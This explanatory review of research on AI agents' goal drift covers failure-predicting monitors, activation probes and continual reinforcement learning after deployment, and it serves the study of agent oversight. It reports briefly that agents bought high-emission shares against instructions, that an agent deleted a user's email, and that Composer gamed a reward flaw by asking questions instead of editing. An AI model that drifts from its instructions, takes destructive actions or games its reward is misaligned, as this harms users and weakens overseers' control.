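Shen and colleagues built a monitor for goal drift, which they call a steering agent. It supervises another agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The steering agent reads the question, everything the working agent has done so far and the number of turns the working agent has left.

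It first makes a yes-or-no judgment. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the software can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without waiting for the model to write anything. It turns them into a priority score v between 0 and 1:

z = log p(yes) − log p(no)

v = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, z is about 1.10 and v is 0.75, which is the same as odds of 3 to 1.

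The software compares this score with a soft threshold, so a higher score makes an intervention more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The odds of intervening are the odds of the score divided by the odds of the threshold. For example, a score of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1, and a threshold of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing them gives odds of 1 to 3, a 25% chance of intervening. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the chance to 75%. A developer can therefore change how often the steering agent intervenes without retraining it.

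When the model decides to intervene, it reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, which might name the exact search to run next. The working agent sees the note for only one action. Deciding whether to intervene takes about 0.3 seconds and producing a note takes about 30, so it makes sense to check constantly but write notes sparingly.

Shen and colleagues train both abilities by comparing what happens with and without a note. They take a point partway through an earlier attempt and have the steering agent write four different notes. The working agent then finishes the task twice after each note and twice with no note. Training changes only the steering agent's weights.

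Suppose the attempts without a note score 0.5 on average, and those with the four notes score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The notes changed the score by 0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the average change, 0.2, is the measured priority of that point. Training teaches the yes-or-no judgment to rank this point above points where notes make less difference. Training for the notes themselves uses the group-relative method, and the group includes the result without a note. The average of all five results is 0.5, so the first note becomes more likely and the last two less likely.

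This procedure never measures drift. The yes-or-no judgment is about whether the next action will strongly influence the outcome. Only the size of the change matters, so a point where every note makes things worse also counts as high priority. Training can reinforce a harmful note if the other notes were worse. For example, if the score is 0.8 with no note and 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 with the four notes, the average of all five is 0.4, so the note that scored 0.6 becomes more likely.

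### What steering gained

The working agent used Qwen2.5-7B, and the steering agent used Qwen3-8B, a newer and stronger model. The score was the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100, averaged over seven question sets. Shen and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B write a plan in advance or check the final answer, with the same kind of training.

| Supervision | Average score | Gain | Working agent's turns per task |
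|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.70 | | 6.4 |
| Steering, untrained | 44.54 | +1.84 | 6.5 |
| Answer check, trained | 44.87 | +2.17 | 6.8 |
| Advance plan, trained | 45.91 | +3.21 | 8.8 |
| Steering, trained | 49.36 | +6.66 | 6.2 |

The trained steering agent intervened only 0.93 times per task, and each note added about seven points on average. When Shen and colleagues lowered the threshold so that it intervened as often as possible, presumably before nearly every action, its gain rose to 17.11 points, the best result. Each note then added less, about three points if the agent gave about six notes per task.

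Some of the gain probably comes from the supervisor's skill. A stronger model that tells a weaker one what to search for is doing part of the task, and the comparison doesn't include a score for Qwen3-8B answering the questions alone. The same steering agent raised Llama-3.1-8B from 33.14 to 48.92, almost level with the steered Qwen agent, although Llama had started nearly ten points behind. One would expect this if much of the ability came from the supervisor.

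Steering was harder in a team of five agents (a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser) that passed work to each other. The steering agent could attach a note to a piece of work or send it back. An untrained steering agent lowered the team's score by 1.04 points when it acted on about a quarter of turns. When it acted at every handover, it lowered the score by 7.14 points and raised the team's turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. A trained one raised the score by 3.90 points when it acted on about a quarter of turns and by 5.34 points when it acted at every handover. The gains came mainly from questions that require several facts. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, even the trained agent lowered the score.

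### Is repeated searching goal drift?

In Shen and colleagues' main example of drift, an agent continues a step towards its goal after that step has stopped being useful. It finds an actress's name, then keeps searching for the same film. Something similar happened in part of the share-trading experiment, where agents kept pursuing a temporary goal after they should have moved to the final one.

But the searching agent has no competing goal. It is still pursuing the original one, in that all its actions concern the question and it will give an answer if it finds one. It may have failed to recognise that it already has the name, or to work out what to look up next. The trading agent, by contrast, buys high-emission shares against its instructions, and doing that more efficiently would make matters worse.

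Repeated searching is therefore better described as getting stuck than as drift. It can turn into drift if the agent ends up writing a report about the film, but the scores don't separate the two. The 6.66 points measure how much well-timed advice helped a weak search agent, not how often that agent had abandoned its goal or how often a note brought it back.

### An experiment in which timing made little difference

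*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared scheduled corrections with triggered ones. Models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The instructions described the student's symptoms, such as losing focus and interrupting people. Researchers use simulated students like this to test teaching software, and the tests work only if the model stays in character.

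The experiment covered 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models as the student. After every four turns, four models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total out of 54. Without intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, although the description stayed in the system prompt throughout.

On the fixed schedule, the student received a correction after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. With the trigger, it received one whenever its total had moved about 4.3 points or more from the first rating. The correction was either a two-sentence reminder to stay in character or the full description again. For a third kind of correction, tested only with the trigger, another model compared each symptom's rating with its first rating and wrote an instruction about what to change. The table shows how much each approach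 slowed the decline after the second rating.

| Correction | Fixed schedule | Triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 22% | 27% |
| Full description | 35% | 38% |
| Instruction tailored to recent behaviour | Not tested | 87% |

The small advantage of triggered timing could easily be chance (adjusted p = 0.77). Triggered timing also used more corrections, with a median of five for the short reminder and four for the full description, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that a trigger acts only after the behaviour has noticeably changed. Their threshold was also low enough that the student crossed it most of the time.

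The tailored instructions did far better, but the model that wrote them was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms used to score the result, so its instructions may have steered the student toward a good score on that scale. The experiment also didn't test tailored instructions on a fixed schedule, so it's unclear how much the trigger contributed. Finally, staying in character differs from pursuing a task, because a student who gradually sounds less distracted has drifted without leaving a task unfinished.

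### How both results can hold

Leins and colleagues kept the text of the correction the same and changed its timing, which made little difference. Shen and colleagues used training to change both the text and the timing, but they did not test their trained notes at fixed intervals. Their most frequent setting was closest to a fixed schedule, and it scored highest. Neither experiment shows that triggered timing improves results when interventions are frequent.

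The tasks also differ in how much timing could matter. A persona fades gradually, so a correction on turn 12 may help about as much as one on turn 16. At some points in a search, one choice, such as which name to look up next, decides the rest. Shen and colleagues trained their monitor to find those points, while Leins and colleagues intervened once behaviour had already changed past a simple threshold.

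A test on programming agents fits this explanation. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to monitor an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects. At each inspection, the monitor either gave advice or, if the agent was in serious trouble, discarded its next action and made it try again. The adaptive schedule began with an inspection after five steps. Each time the monitor only gave advice, the wait grew by two steps, up to 20. When the monitor discarded an action, the wait went back to five.

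The researchers also ran the same monitor at fixed intervals, which separates the effect of timing from the effect of the advice.

| Schedule | Inspections per task | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 17.0% |
| Every 7 steps | 5.1 | 33.3% |
| Adaptive | 5.9 | 42.3% |
| Every 5 steps | 8.0 | 42.0% |
| Every 3 steps | 12.5 | 45.7% |

Adaptive timing fixed as many bugs as inspecting every five steps, with about a quarter fewer inspections. Inspecting every three steps fixed slightly more bugs than adaptive timing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

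The nine-point lead over the seven-step schedule is only limited evidence for adaptive timing on a limited budget, because the adaptive schedule fixed between 34.0% and 42.3% of the bugs, depending on its settings. When it started with a wait of seven steps, it made 4.6 inspections per task and fixed 36.0%, only 2.7 points more than the fixed seven-step schedule. Adaptive timing probably saves some inspections, but it is unclear how many.

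Stronger agents also gained less. The same monitor raised GPT-5-mini by 4.7 points, from 48.3% to 53.0%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash by 25 points. Most of the errors the monitor corrected were mistakes in reasoning, such as editing the wrong part of the code, which a reminder of the goal would not have fixed.

Wang and colleagues examined 284 failed runs, and in 112 of them the agent accepted sound guidance but strayed from it over the next steps. It ignored the guidance completely in only eight. They suggest that the monitor keep a checklist of the problems it has raised and block the final submission until the agent has dealt with them all.

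### The cost of interrupting

A monitor that predicts failure well can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUC was 0.94, meaning it gave a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the monitor predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require facts from several articles, these interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38%, but hardly changed that of another, GLM-4.7.

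The explanation is that interventions rescue some tasks and disrupt others. If p is the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins, then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention raises the success rate only if p, the share of tasks the agent would fail without it, is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of those failures it rescues and d is the share of would-be successes it ruins. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, which implies a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. At the same rates, an agent that fails half its tasks would lose 22 points. In the full test on ALFWorld, the best statistically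 significant gain was 2.8 points.

Better prediction of failure would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs certain to fail would add 4 to 8 points on the question-answering test. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the start, when an agent often had the right answer and abandoned it after being interrupted. The interventions were crude, because they warned the agent that it was likely to fail without telling it what to change. But more detailed feedback didn't reliably help either, and it reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

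Training a monitor to predict whether an interruption will help seems more promising. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to review a programming agent's actions before they run. It can allow an action, prompt the agent to reconsider, or pause for a human. It learned from a larger model that was also shown what happened next. With the monitor, Qwen3-Coder fixed 22 of 50 bugs instead of 15, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 33 instead of 30.

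Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of the trained critic's 242 interventions beneficial and 27 harmful. A critic that gave feedback every five steps made 284 interventions, but only three were beneficial, and it turned six successes into failures. Most of the difference came from training rather than timing. An untrained model of the same size that reviewed every action in advance also did badly, with one beneficial intervention out of 24.

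Checking an action before it runs can prevent damage that a later reminder would come too late to stop. If a monitor had stopped the agent in Summer Yue's inbox before its first deletion, there would have been nothing to restore. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents working in a command line. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. A monitor that waits for obvious drift would often act too late.

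### Can a monitor detect drift itself?

Most of these monitors look for failure or for a good moment to help, but a drift detector has to compare the agent's behaviour with its goal. *AgentTether* (2026) converts the current goal and the next action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how far apart they are. It is strictest about destructive actions and most lenient about gathering information. For high-risk cases, a language model confirms the drift before the monitor intervenes.

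It also uses a moving average of recent scores, so that one exploratory step doesn't set off an alarm. Suppose each new score counts for 30% of the average and the alarm sounds at 0.5. If an agent has been scoring 0.1 and one odd step scores 0.9, the average rises only to 0.34. A second such step brings it to 0.51 and triggers the alarm. Averaging therefore delays the alarm by one step, which may be too long if the first step deleted something.

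Comparing the meaning of an agent's actions with its goal can miss drift. Buying shares in an oil company and buying shares in a wind farm are similar actions, and both resemble the goal of managing a portfolio, but only the wind farm purchase fits an instruction to cut emissions. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* combines meaning with the structure and timing of a conversation in a running score that correlated above 0.82 with human ratings of drift. The score is designed never to fall as the conversation continues, so it could show that an agent had drifted but not that it had recovered.

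The longer a task runs, the more likely a monitor is to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly raises an alarm at 1% of checks, and the errors are independent, an agent that never drifts still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives the monitor an error budget that sets the balance between false alarms and missed failures.

Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers find the weights by comparing activations from failed runs with activations from successful runs.

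*Goal-Drift Probes* describes such probes for an agent using Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld. They identified which task the agent was working on with 83.4% balanced accuracy, so the activations carried information about the goal. Other probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or higher after the researchers removed information about the step number, so these probes were not relying only on how late a step was. On separately collected runs, the AUC was lower, at 0.88 to 0.91. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B.

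Despite their name, these probes predict failure in general rather than drift specifically. Different kinds of failure produced similar activation patterns, which the researchers interpret as a single "about-to-fail" direction. The probe could trigger when an agent can't find a mug or when it has forgotten that it needs one.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, give another reason for caution. Their probes on three small models could often predict failure from the first round of a crafting game or a shopping task, before the agent could have drifted. The probes may therefore be recognising tasks that are too hard for the model rather than drift. Ruan and colleagues use the predictions to save computation by abandoning attempts they expect to fail, which doesn't require knowing why an attempt will fail. They also tested ALFWorld, the game in which *Goal-Drift Probes*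 reports high accuracy, but they treat it as a case where the signal is weak.

A probe for drift itself would need training examples in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, as in the share-trading simulation. It would also need testing on current models, because the evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters doing simple tasks in games and a simulated shop. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, so people who use Claude or GPT through an ordinary interface would depend on the developer to run one.

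## How can a model go on learning from reinforcement after it is deployed?

A developer can keep training a deployed model on how people respond to it. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, already does this and releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Researchers have also trained private copies of small models on users' replies, and have altered an agent's choices without changing its weights. Their experiments measure whether the model does better in later conversations or attempts, not whether an agent stays on its goal during one long task.

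*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as using past work and feedback to update the model's weights, the scaffold's lasting state (such as stored memories and skills), or both. Methods differ in which of these they change, how soon an update arrives and who gets it.

| What adapts | Typical signal | When the update arrives | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Suggestions accepted, edits kept, complaints | Every few hours | Every user |
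| A private copy | Replies, corrections, tool errors | After a few conversations | One user or firm |
| An agent's choices, with fixed weights | Scores of earlier attempts | On the next attempt | That agent |

### Learning from every user at once

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or ignores it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so these choices provide a huge amount of feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains on it.

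Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

expected reward for showing the suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so making no suggestion is better in that case. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code.

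This kind of training needs data on how users respond to the current model's suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect data again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected. This is useful in an editor, but it is much less to learn than how to keep to a goal for hours.

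RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced Cursor's method with open software. An editor plugin reports whether the user accepts a suggestion within ten seconds. RLinf had too few real users, so it had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The small model may partly have learned to write what DeepSeek scores highly. The result shows that the training software works, but gives little evidence about learning from people.

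In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its programming agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and, if the model hasn't become noticeably worse at anything, releases it to every user whose requests go to Composer.

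Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the trained version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they come from programmers doing their own work, and hardly any other evidence on deployment RL does.

Composer's tasks were mostly short, and users usually responded within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. It will also be harder to tell from the feedback where in those hours the agent went wrong.

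### Training a private copy on corrections

A shared model can't easily learn that one user hates bullet points and another wants them everywhere. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can learn such preferences from ordinary use of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. The system treats what follows each action, such as the user's reply or a tool's output, as feedback on that action. A second model, the judge, reads the action and the feedback and scores the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The reward is the majority vote. For example, a passing test counts in the action's favour, and a repeated request from the user counts against it.

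A score can't tell the model what to do differently, but a reply often can. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and works out how likely the same model would have been to write each token of its answer had it seen the hint. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities, so that next time it behaves as if someone had already given it the hint. For each token, the size of the push depends on

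log p(token, with the hint) − log p(token, without the hint)

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of starting a numbered list, and a 10% chance once it has read that the user dislikes lists. The difference in log probability is log(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8. The system limits it to −1 because very large differences made training unstable.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They used a model with four billion parameters and updated it after every 16 samples. They counted a preference as learned once the model's first reply satisfied the user in three conversations in a row, before the user had mentioned the preference. The table gives the average number of conversations this took.

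| Method | Three users share one model | Each user has a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than using Mem0, which stores notes without changing the model. Unlike trained weights, the notes take up space in the context, but a user can read and delete them.

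Sharing a model sped up learning, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a connection between the three preferences, but the shared model may simply have had more to learn from. If the table counts each user's own conversations, the shared model had learned from about 30 by the time it satisfied everyone. The users also brought different kinds of work, so the model could infer from the request which style to use. It would have had more trouble with two teachers who wanted opposite styles.

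A reply can arrive mid-task, so if the weights update every 16 samples, a long session could in principle change them before it ends. The experiment didn't test whether that helps, because it scored only the first reply in each conversation. The preferences were also simple enough for a rule to check. For example, the teaching assistant rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens.

### Situations that happen only once

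Developers usually train agents in simulated environments where the agent can try the same task many times, as GRPO requires. A real customer makes a request once, and the agent can't go back and try another answer.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a training service designed for this situation. The service stores each attempt with its reward and trains on it several times, a technique called experience replay. To keep the updates small, it trains only an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that adjusts the main model. It loads the new adapter into the running model, so the agent keeps working while training continues.

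Replaying stored attempts makes better use of scarce data, but those attempts come from older versions of the model. To correct for this, training weights each action by its current probability divided by its probability when it was recorded. An action that had a 20% chance then and has a 30% chance now gets a weight of 1.5. A limit keeps these weights from having too much influence. Even with this correction, attempts can be kept too long. With one training method, performance improved as attempts were kept for longer, up to 25 updates, but collapsed when they were kept for 50.

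The test is unusually close to the problem of keeping a goal. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, received system prompts containing several complex rules, and another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Before training, these attacks had reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance with the rules from 54.3% to 27.2%. The model then worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and Fallah and colleagues tested it after each group.

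| Method | Final success, all groups | Success on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that train on a score. Self-distillation trains the model towards what it would have done after reading written feedback, much as OpenClaw-RL does with hints. Putting past examples in the prompt made the agent perform slightly worse than it did with no adaptation.

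The 61.2% success on unseen groups matters most, because it clearly shows that the model learned something general about keeping to its rules rather than just memorising answers to the scenarios it trained on. But every scenario was of the same type, a program could check compliance, and the attacks took place in conversations, not over days of work. Learning to resist hostile users doesn't necessarily teach an agent to resist the influence of its own earlier mistakes.

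### Turning lessons into weights without a reward

A model can also learn from deployment without reinforcement. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which nobody scores the model's attempts. Instead, the model writes down what it learned from them, and training then builds those lessons into its weights.

They tested the method on two small puzzle games whose rules they had removed from the prompt. In one, Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole. After each series of games, the model read the records and wrote general lessons about the rules and how to win. A frozen copy of the model, with these lessons in its prompt, then acted as teacher. Training moved the model, which couldn't see the lessons, towards the teacher's probabilities.

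A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 7.3% of Frozen Lake puzzles at first, 23.8% with the lessons in its prompt, and 31.1% after training on the lessons, without them in its prompt. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5%, 18.2% and 21.4% under the same three conditions. Dong and colleagues think the trained models did best because training applies the lessons to many situations that the teacher never had in its records.

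Training on the lessons worked better than training on the raw game records behind them. When Dong and colleagues trained the Sokoban model on the records, it solved 7.8% of puzzles, practically no improvement. On Frozen Lake, lessons from a larger model raised the success rate to only 22.7%, less than the model's own lessons did. A stronger player's advice may depend on skills that the weaker one doesn't have.

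Much of the improvement in these systems seems to come from written explanations rather than rewards. Self-distillation was the best method in *CLaaS*, and hints improved on rewards alone in *OpenClaw-RL*. An explanation can be about the goal ("the user asked for the same program, so don't redesign it"), while a score of −1 doesn't show what went wrong. Learning from hints alone was slow in *OpenClaw-RL*, though, because many replies contain no correction to learn from.

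### Shifting an agent's choices without training

A scaffold can also use the outcomes of earlier attempts to change what an agent does next while the weights stay fixed. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store a compact description of each situation the agent met, the action it took and how well things went afterwards. When the agent reaches a similar situation, the software looks up the closest matches and compares the results of each possible action with the average:

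Â(s, a) = average result of action a in situations like s − average result of all actions in situations like s

The model has already given each action a score z, called a logit, which determines its probability. The software adjusts it:

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β Â(s, a)

The number β sets how much weight the agent's memory gets relative to the model's original scores. The adjusted scores become probabilities in the same way that attention scores become shares. Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment is the best possible when the goal is to maximize expected results minus a penalty, set by β, for moving away from the original model.

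In one example, an agent has to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site, where they are under "Marketing". The model gives clicking "Catalog" a score of 0.90 and clicking "Marketing" a score of 0.70, so it would choose Catalog 55% of the time if these were the only options.

Suppose the memory holds 12 similar moments. The agent clicked Catalog in seven of them, with an average result of 0.2, and Marketing in five, with an average of 0.8. The overall average is 0.45, so Catalog's advantage is −0.25 and Marketing's is +0.35. With β = 2, the new scores are

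Catalog: 0.90 + 2 × (−0.25) = 0.40

Marketing: 0.70 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.40

Li and colleagues report these adjusted scores (the 12 memories are invented to match them). The agent now chooses Marketing 73% of the time. If Marketing later stops working, new results will lower its score.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash tried each task five times. On the fifth attempt it completed 51.4% of them, compared with 36.3% for the same agent without memory and 43.0% for the best of the other memory methods. In the text adventure Zork 1, it scored 69 in the 50th game, compared with 10 without memory.

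Most of the improvement comes from the remembered information rather than from adjusting the probabilities. Li and colleagues also tried putting the same memories in the prompt. On the administration site, average success was 39.5% without memory, 48.4% with the memories in the prompt and 52.3% with adjusted probabilities. On a discussion site, the figures were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. The adjustment still adds something, perhaps because its effect doesn't depend on how much attention the model gives to the memories amid the rest of the context.

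This method can hardly help within one long task, because it adds to its memory only after an attempt ends, when another model reviews the record and scores each step. A scaffold could get around this by treating each part of a large job as a separate attempt. That would work better for the Bun port, where the agents translated many similar pieces of code, than for a single long investigation. The method also can't suggest an action that the model would never have proposed itself, and if the reviewing model credits the wrong step, the agent will learn the wrong lesson.

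### Forgetting earlier skills

Training a neural network on something new can make it worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a company that trained its agent on a year of customer-service conversations might find that the agent had become worse at programming.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on language models and robot-control models. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more the further their behaviour on the new task moved from that of the original model. Reinforcement learning changes this behaviour less because it strengthens answers the model already gives, while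 example answers can be very different from the model's own.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in training without rewards. The model's ability to follow general instructions stayed close to its original level when it trained on its own answers, but clearly declined when it copied answers written by the teacher.

The choice of method matters within reinforcement learning too. In *CLaaS*, REINFORCE++ lost about twice as many points on earlier scenarios as self-distillation did. Those scenarios were all of the same kind, so the figures don't measure whether the model became worse at mathematics or programming. All these tests were also short, whereas Cursor's five-hour cycle allows more than 1,700 updates a year, over which small losses could add up.

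### Noisy and delayed signals

A user might delete good code because the plan has changed, or keep bad code because nobody has noticed the bug. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's training signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to see any progress.

Detecting a gain as small as Cursor's takes a lot of feedback. Suppose users normally keep half of an agent's edits, and a new version raises that by 2.28%, to about 51.1%. A test would need around 30,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor can collect that many quickly, but a single programmer who accepts or rejects 50 edits a day would need more than three years to judge enough edits for both versions.

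A private copy therefore can't learn from the same weak signals as a shared model. It needs more informative feedback, such as an explicit correction, and has to learn from each piece more than once.

Delayed reward is a separate problem, because a single reward at the end of a task credits every step equally. Scoring each step helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues added the judge's score for each step to the reward for the final result, accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent solving mathematics problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one operating a computer's graphical interface. The judge requires extra computing power, and it evaluates only one action and its immediate result at a time, which may not be enough to detect an agent working competently on the wrong task.

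### Many versions and constant testing

Storing and running a private model for every customer is much easier with adapters than with full copies. A typical adapter represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of width 16 for that grid needs 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

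No one seems to have published measurements of what it costs to run thousands of such copies while they all keep learning. Fallah and colleagues used two high-end graphics processors for a single eight-billion-parameter model, one to run it and the other to train it. Li and colleagues put the cost of conventionally training a 70-billion-parameter model for web tasks at about $9,900, compared with $290 for their method, which involves no training. The two figures are for different models, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

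Testing is harder when the model keeps changing. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, but a 12-hour test like those in *EdgeBench* does not fit in a five-hour cycle. Goal drift on long tasks is therefore one of the problems that quick tests are most likely to miss. Some changes appear only when the model is in use. For example, Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, because a flaw in the reward had taught it to ask questions instead of taking risks.

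Private copies make this worse, since developers can learn little about the other copies by testing one. A firm would also find it harder to investigate an accident if the model that caused it had been updated several times since. Developers can keep old versions for this purpose and return to one if a new version misbehaves, but someone has to notice the misbehaviour first.

### Should a deployed model ever stop learning?

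Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is usually a mistake for a system to stop learning after release if it still receives a reward and works in a world too complex for it to master. The world keeps changing, partly because of what the system itself does, and people also change what they want from it. A fixed model gets worse until somebody retrains it, so the best system would be one that never stops learning. They accept that some problems don't need continued learning, such as checkers once a program has completely solved it.

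Their two examples are Cursor Tab and Lyft. In 2021, Lyft began using reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers, and it kept updating the system from the results. Each match moves a driver across the city, changing which matches are possible next. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, which brought in over $30 million in extra annual revenue. Before using the system everywhere, Lyft compared it with the old method by repeatedly switching between the two in live service.

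Developers already retrain their models regularly. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain, but they object to waiting for a person to decide. That wait is useful when an agent has access to someone's email or code, because it gives the developer a chance to find out what the model has learned before users depend on it.

Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by pointing out that fixed systems also become unsafe as conditions change. This argument is more convincing for a robot whose joints wear out than for a language model porting a program. The model's weights don't wear, and it can read about new libraries or requirements in its context. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a limited context can support enough learning of this kind.

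Both of their successful examples also had quick, plentiful and easily measured rewards. Lyft knows within minutes whether a ride went ahead, but someone who gives an agent a week's work provides at most one judgment, at the end. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where developers can trust the reward, so it applies to long agent tasks only if those tasks have a trustworthy reward that reflects what the user actually asked for.

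### Do frontier laboratories train models during a task?

No frontier laboratory is publicly known to update a model's weights in response to a user's task while that task is still running. Some may do so, since laboratories publish little about how they run their models. In 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months.

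*Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the agents that businesses use as still static after release, and attributes this more to missing infrastructure than to weak algorithms. Businesses have no standard way to record feedback on each step of an agent's work, or to turn customers' data into training material under proper controls. They also lack software that can decide when to update the model's weights and when to change the scaffold instead.

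Cursor comes closest to updating a model in the middle of a task. An 11-day task could span more than 50 of its releases, so one step could run on the old weights and the next on new ones. But the new weights would be trained on other people's sessions and would contain nothing about this user's goal. The new version would also inherit a context full of the old version's work. Inherited histories caused several models to drift from their goal in experiments by Menon and colleagues, so replacing the weights halfway through a task wouldn't necessarily bring an agent back to its goal.

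## Would that reinforcement strengthen the goal the agent was given?

Deployment RL could make a model better at following whatever goal it receives, because doing so can earn rewards across many tasks. It is poorly suited to strengthening one goal during a single task, because the reward usually comes too late and contains too little information. Even the general benefit is unproven, since no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured goal drift before and after continued reinforcement learning. Training also strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may not be what the user asked for.

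### A general habit or attachment to one goal?

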